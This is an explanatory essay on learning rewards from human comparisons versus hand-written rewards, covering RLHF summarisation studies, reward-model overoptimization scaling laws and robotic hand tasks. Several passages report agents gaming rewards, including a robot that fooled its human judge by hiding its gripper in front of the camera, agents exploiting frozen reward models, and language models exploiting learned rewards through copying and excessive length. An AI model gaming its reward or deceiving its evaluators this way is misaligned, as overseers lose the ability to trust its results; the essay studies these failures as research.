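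Harder judgements take much more work to collect. Stiennon and colleagues gathered about 65,000 comparisons of written summaries, which took thousands of hours of paid labour. The researchers also spent a lot of time training the labellers, answering their questions and checking their work. For a task like this, learning the reward spares researchers from writing a formula, but they have to define good judgement and get many people to apply it consistently.

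### Goals that are hard to write down

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) focuses on tasks that have no ready-made reward. It gives Dota 2 as an example of a task that does have one, since the game has a clear winner. Answering emails or running a business has no such signal, and success depends on what the user wants.

Their proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If both are true, people can train an agent to do things they could not do themselves, since they only have to recognise success.

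OpenAI Five and Dactyl provide little evidence about the argument for learning rewards from human comparisons, because a program could measure success in both tasks. They show that hand-written rewards can work in such tasks, but they don't show what to do when a program can't measure success.

Language provides a better test. Ziegler and colleagues started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five and Dactyl, then trained the language model on

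R = r − β log(π / ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the original. If a text becomes ten times as likely as before, for example, it costs 2.3β. The average of log(π/ρ) over the new model's own output is called the KL divergence, and later researchers use it to measure how far training has gone. When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty in a test with an automatic reward for positive sentiment, the model produced strings of cheerful words that made no sense.

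Labellers preferred the cheerful model, trained with 5,000 human comparisons, to the original 88% of the time. They also preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained to score well on an automatic classifier of product reviews. Recognising positive reviews was a poor substitute for judging whether a story passage was happy.

Summaries were harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text, though it had learned to skip greetings and other irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they slightly preferred a post's first three sentences to the model's summary. Copying did help keep summaries accurate. In a check of 30 posts, 26 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human examples. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers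 were checking for copied text because this was quick, and so rewarding it more than the researchers intended. When choosing among four options, where random choices would agree 25% of the time, labellers agreed with the researchers only about 40% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues tried again with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. The labellers' agreement with the researchers on which of two summaries was better rose to 77%, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves. This time, summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the learned reward beat the human-written ones in 61% of comparisons. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

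They also compared the learned reward with ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. For each post they generated several candidate summaries and kept the one that scored highest, first with ROUGE and then with the reward model. Choosing from more candidates optimises the score harder. As the number of candidates grew, quality as judged by people peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the learned reward.

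ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. The reward model still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on those summaries.

This is the clearest evidence for learning a reward, because it compares a learned reward with a widely used written one on a task where quality is a matter of judgement. It doesn't rule out a better formula than ROUGE. It also has no close parallel in Dota 2, where the written reward helped an agent towards a goal the game could check.

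The language experiments avoided much of the credit assignment problem that made shaping useful in Dota 2. Stiennon and colleagues gave a reward only when a summary was complete, with no discounting. But each summary had fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words), and each token was one choice, so the algorithm had to divide credit among a few dozen choices at most, instead of the 20,000 in a Dota 2 game. The model could also write fluently before this training began, whereas OpenAI Five started from random weights.

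### Agents exploit learned rewards too

Hand-written rewards can go wrong, as with OpenAI's boat that circled for points, but learned rewards go wrong in similar ways. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people judged clips only at the start of training. The resulting reward model for Pong had learned to penalize losing points but not to reward scoring, and the agent sometimes kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. Leike, Martic and Legg explain that once feedback stops, the agent keeps reaching new situations where the reward model has to extrapolate and can greatly overestimate the reward.

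An agent can also fool the person judging it. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This trick would not have worked on Dactyl's reward, because it used the block's true position in the simulator.

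Ibarz and colleagues tested this kind of failure more systematically. They took reward models from successful Atari runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still learning. The predicted reward rose sharply while the game score fell.

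They found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. When people keep comparing clips during training, they can mark an exploit as bad soon after it becomes common, and the model learns to penalise it. OpenAI's Dota team made a similar correction by hand when it added the lane penalty. A learned reward makes such corrections easier because the person only has to recognise the bad behaviour, but both methods require someone to keep watching what the agent does.

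People judging clips can make the same kind of mistake as people writing rewards. Human answers in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong gave clearly worse results than answers generated from the game score, partly because the annotators had tried to shape the reward by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring. This is much like the bicycle that went in circles, except that the faulty bonus came from comparisons.

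Ziegler and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout their summarisation runs, but found that this made the system hard to debug and the labellers' work hard to check in time. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected comparisons in large batches and retrained between them. This made label quality easier to control, but the reward model stayed fixed for longer while the language model trained against it.

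Learning the reward also doesn't protect against ordinary programming errors. During Ziegler and colleagues' project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward and of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The model's writing stayed fluent, but training pushed it toward the lowest possible ratings. Because the labellers' instructions said to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. OpenAI Five's level-25 bug, by contrast, affected only one event.

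### How far a learned reward can be pushed

Stiennon and colleagues also found that as they trained harder against a reward model, summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. They note that the same thing happens with ROUGE.

Measuring this in detail requires a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller models learned from its labels, and the researchers then optimised against a small model while tracking the gold model's score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold score followed two formulas:

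- choosing the best of n responses: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results. Further optimisation starts to do harm at the peak, where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. A larger reward model or more data moves the peak further out. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

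Random error in the reward model cannot explain the decline on its own. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. True quality therefore still rises with the score, but half as fast. For true quality to fall, high scores must reflect another kind of error, such as rewarding a feature that labellers usually like even when there is so much of it that it does harm.

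Length may be one example. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models came to write summaries of the maximum length allowed. Stiennon and colleagues also found that their reward model was less likely than people to prefer an edit that improved a summary by shortening it.

Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, newer methods that train a language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in judged quality.

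More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the original policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to about 3.3σ, and 100,000 raise the limit to only 3.9σ. Allowing more divergence without collecting more comparisons eventually brings no further benefit, because the policy has used up what the comparisons can tell it about which responses are best.

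In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judge, and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The predicted square root of a logarithm fitted the results closely, and better than the alternatives they tried. As in Gao and colleagues' work, the judge was a model, so the results show how an imperfect copy departs from its original but don't account for human judges' errors.

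This limit helps explain why Dota 2 suited a hand-written reward. OpenAI could get the exact result of every training match from the game without anyone watching. A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons would have had to stay accurate through months of optimisation, as the agent moved from random play to strategies that none of the judges had seen. OpenAI would probably have needed to keep collecting comparisons throughout training from people who could follow play at a professional level.

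### Written rules for language models

Even the systems with learned rewards contained hand-written rules. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation that lacked a full stop in the right range, because a program could easily check this. They also used a formula to penalize moving away from the original model, with a weight β that they either chose or adjusted automatically to reach a target divergence.

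For some language tasks, a rule can score most of what matters. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem against the correct one, or run code on test cases. In this respect, these tasks are more like Dota 2 than summarisation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks of this kind when it trained its model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. People don't have to compare answers to tell which one is correct, though a rule can still miss something that matters, such as whether the explanation is clear.

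### A learned reward for turning a cube

In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to learn a reward from comparisons of short stretches of movement. The task was very close to Dactyl's. A simulated Allegro hand, which has three fingers and a thumb, had to turn a cube or a model of a bunny to a requested orientation.

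The method is designed to cope with wrong answers. If each answer ruled out every reward function that predicted the opposite choice, a single mistake could permanently eliminate the correct one. Xie and colleagues therefore process the answers in batches of ten and keep any reward function that matches enough of them, which means at least eight if they expect up to 20% of the answers to be wrong. To avoid uninformative questions, the program asks only about pairs that the remaining reward functions rank differently.

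A program answered the questions in place of people, using a hand-written reward that penalised the remaining rotation, the object's distance from the centre of the hand, and the distance from the fingertips to the object. The researchers also added a hand-written term to the learned reward to keep the fingertips near the object. Dactyl's reward had no such term. A planner controlled the hand without a trained policy. At each step, it simulated 1,024 possible sequences of movements and used the learned reward to select the next movement.

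Xie and colleagues scored the resulting movements with the original written reward. After 300 correct answers, the average penalty for the cube was about 1.4 times as large as when the planner used the written reward directly. With 400 answers, a fifth of them wrong, it was about 1.7 times as large. In the same two cases, a more standard method based on the Bradley–Terry formula had penalties about 2 and 2.6 times as large.

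The scoring favours the written reward because that reward also defined success. Still, a few hundred comparisons recovered much of what it contained, even though many of the answers were wrong. The method would have saved little work on Dactyl's task, because someone had to write the reward before the program could answer any questions. It would be more useful for qualities that a simulator can't measure, such as whether a person finds the hand's movements natural, but testing that would require human judges.
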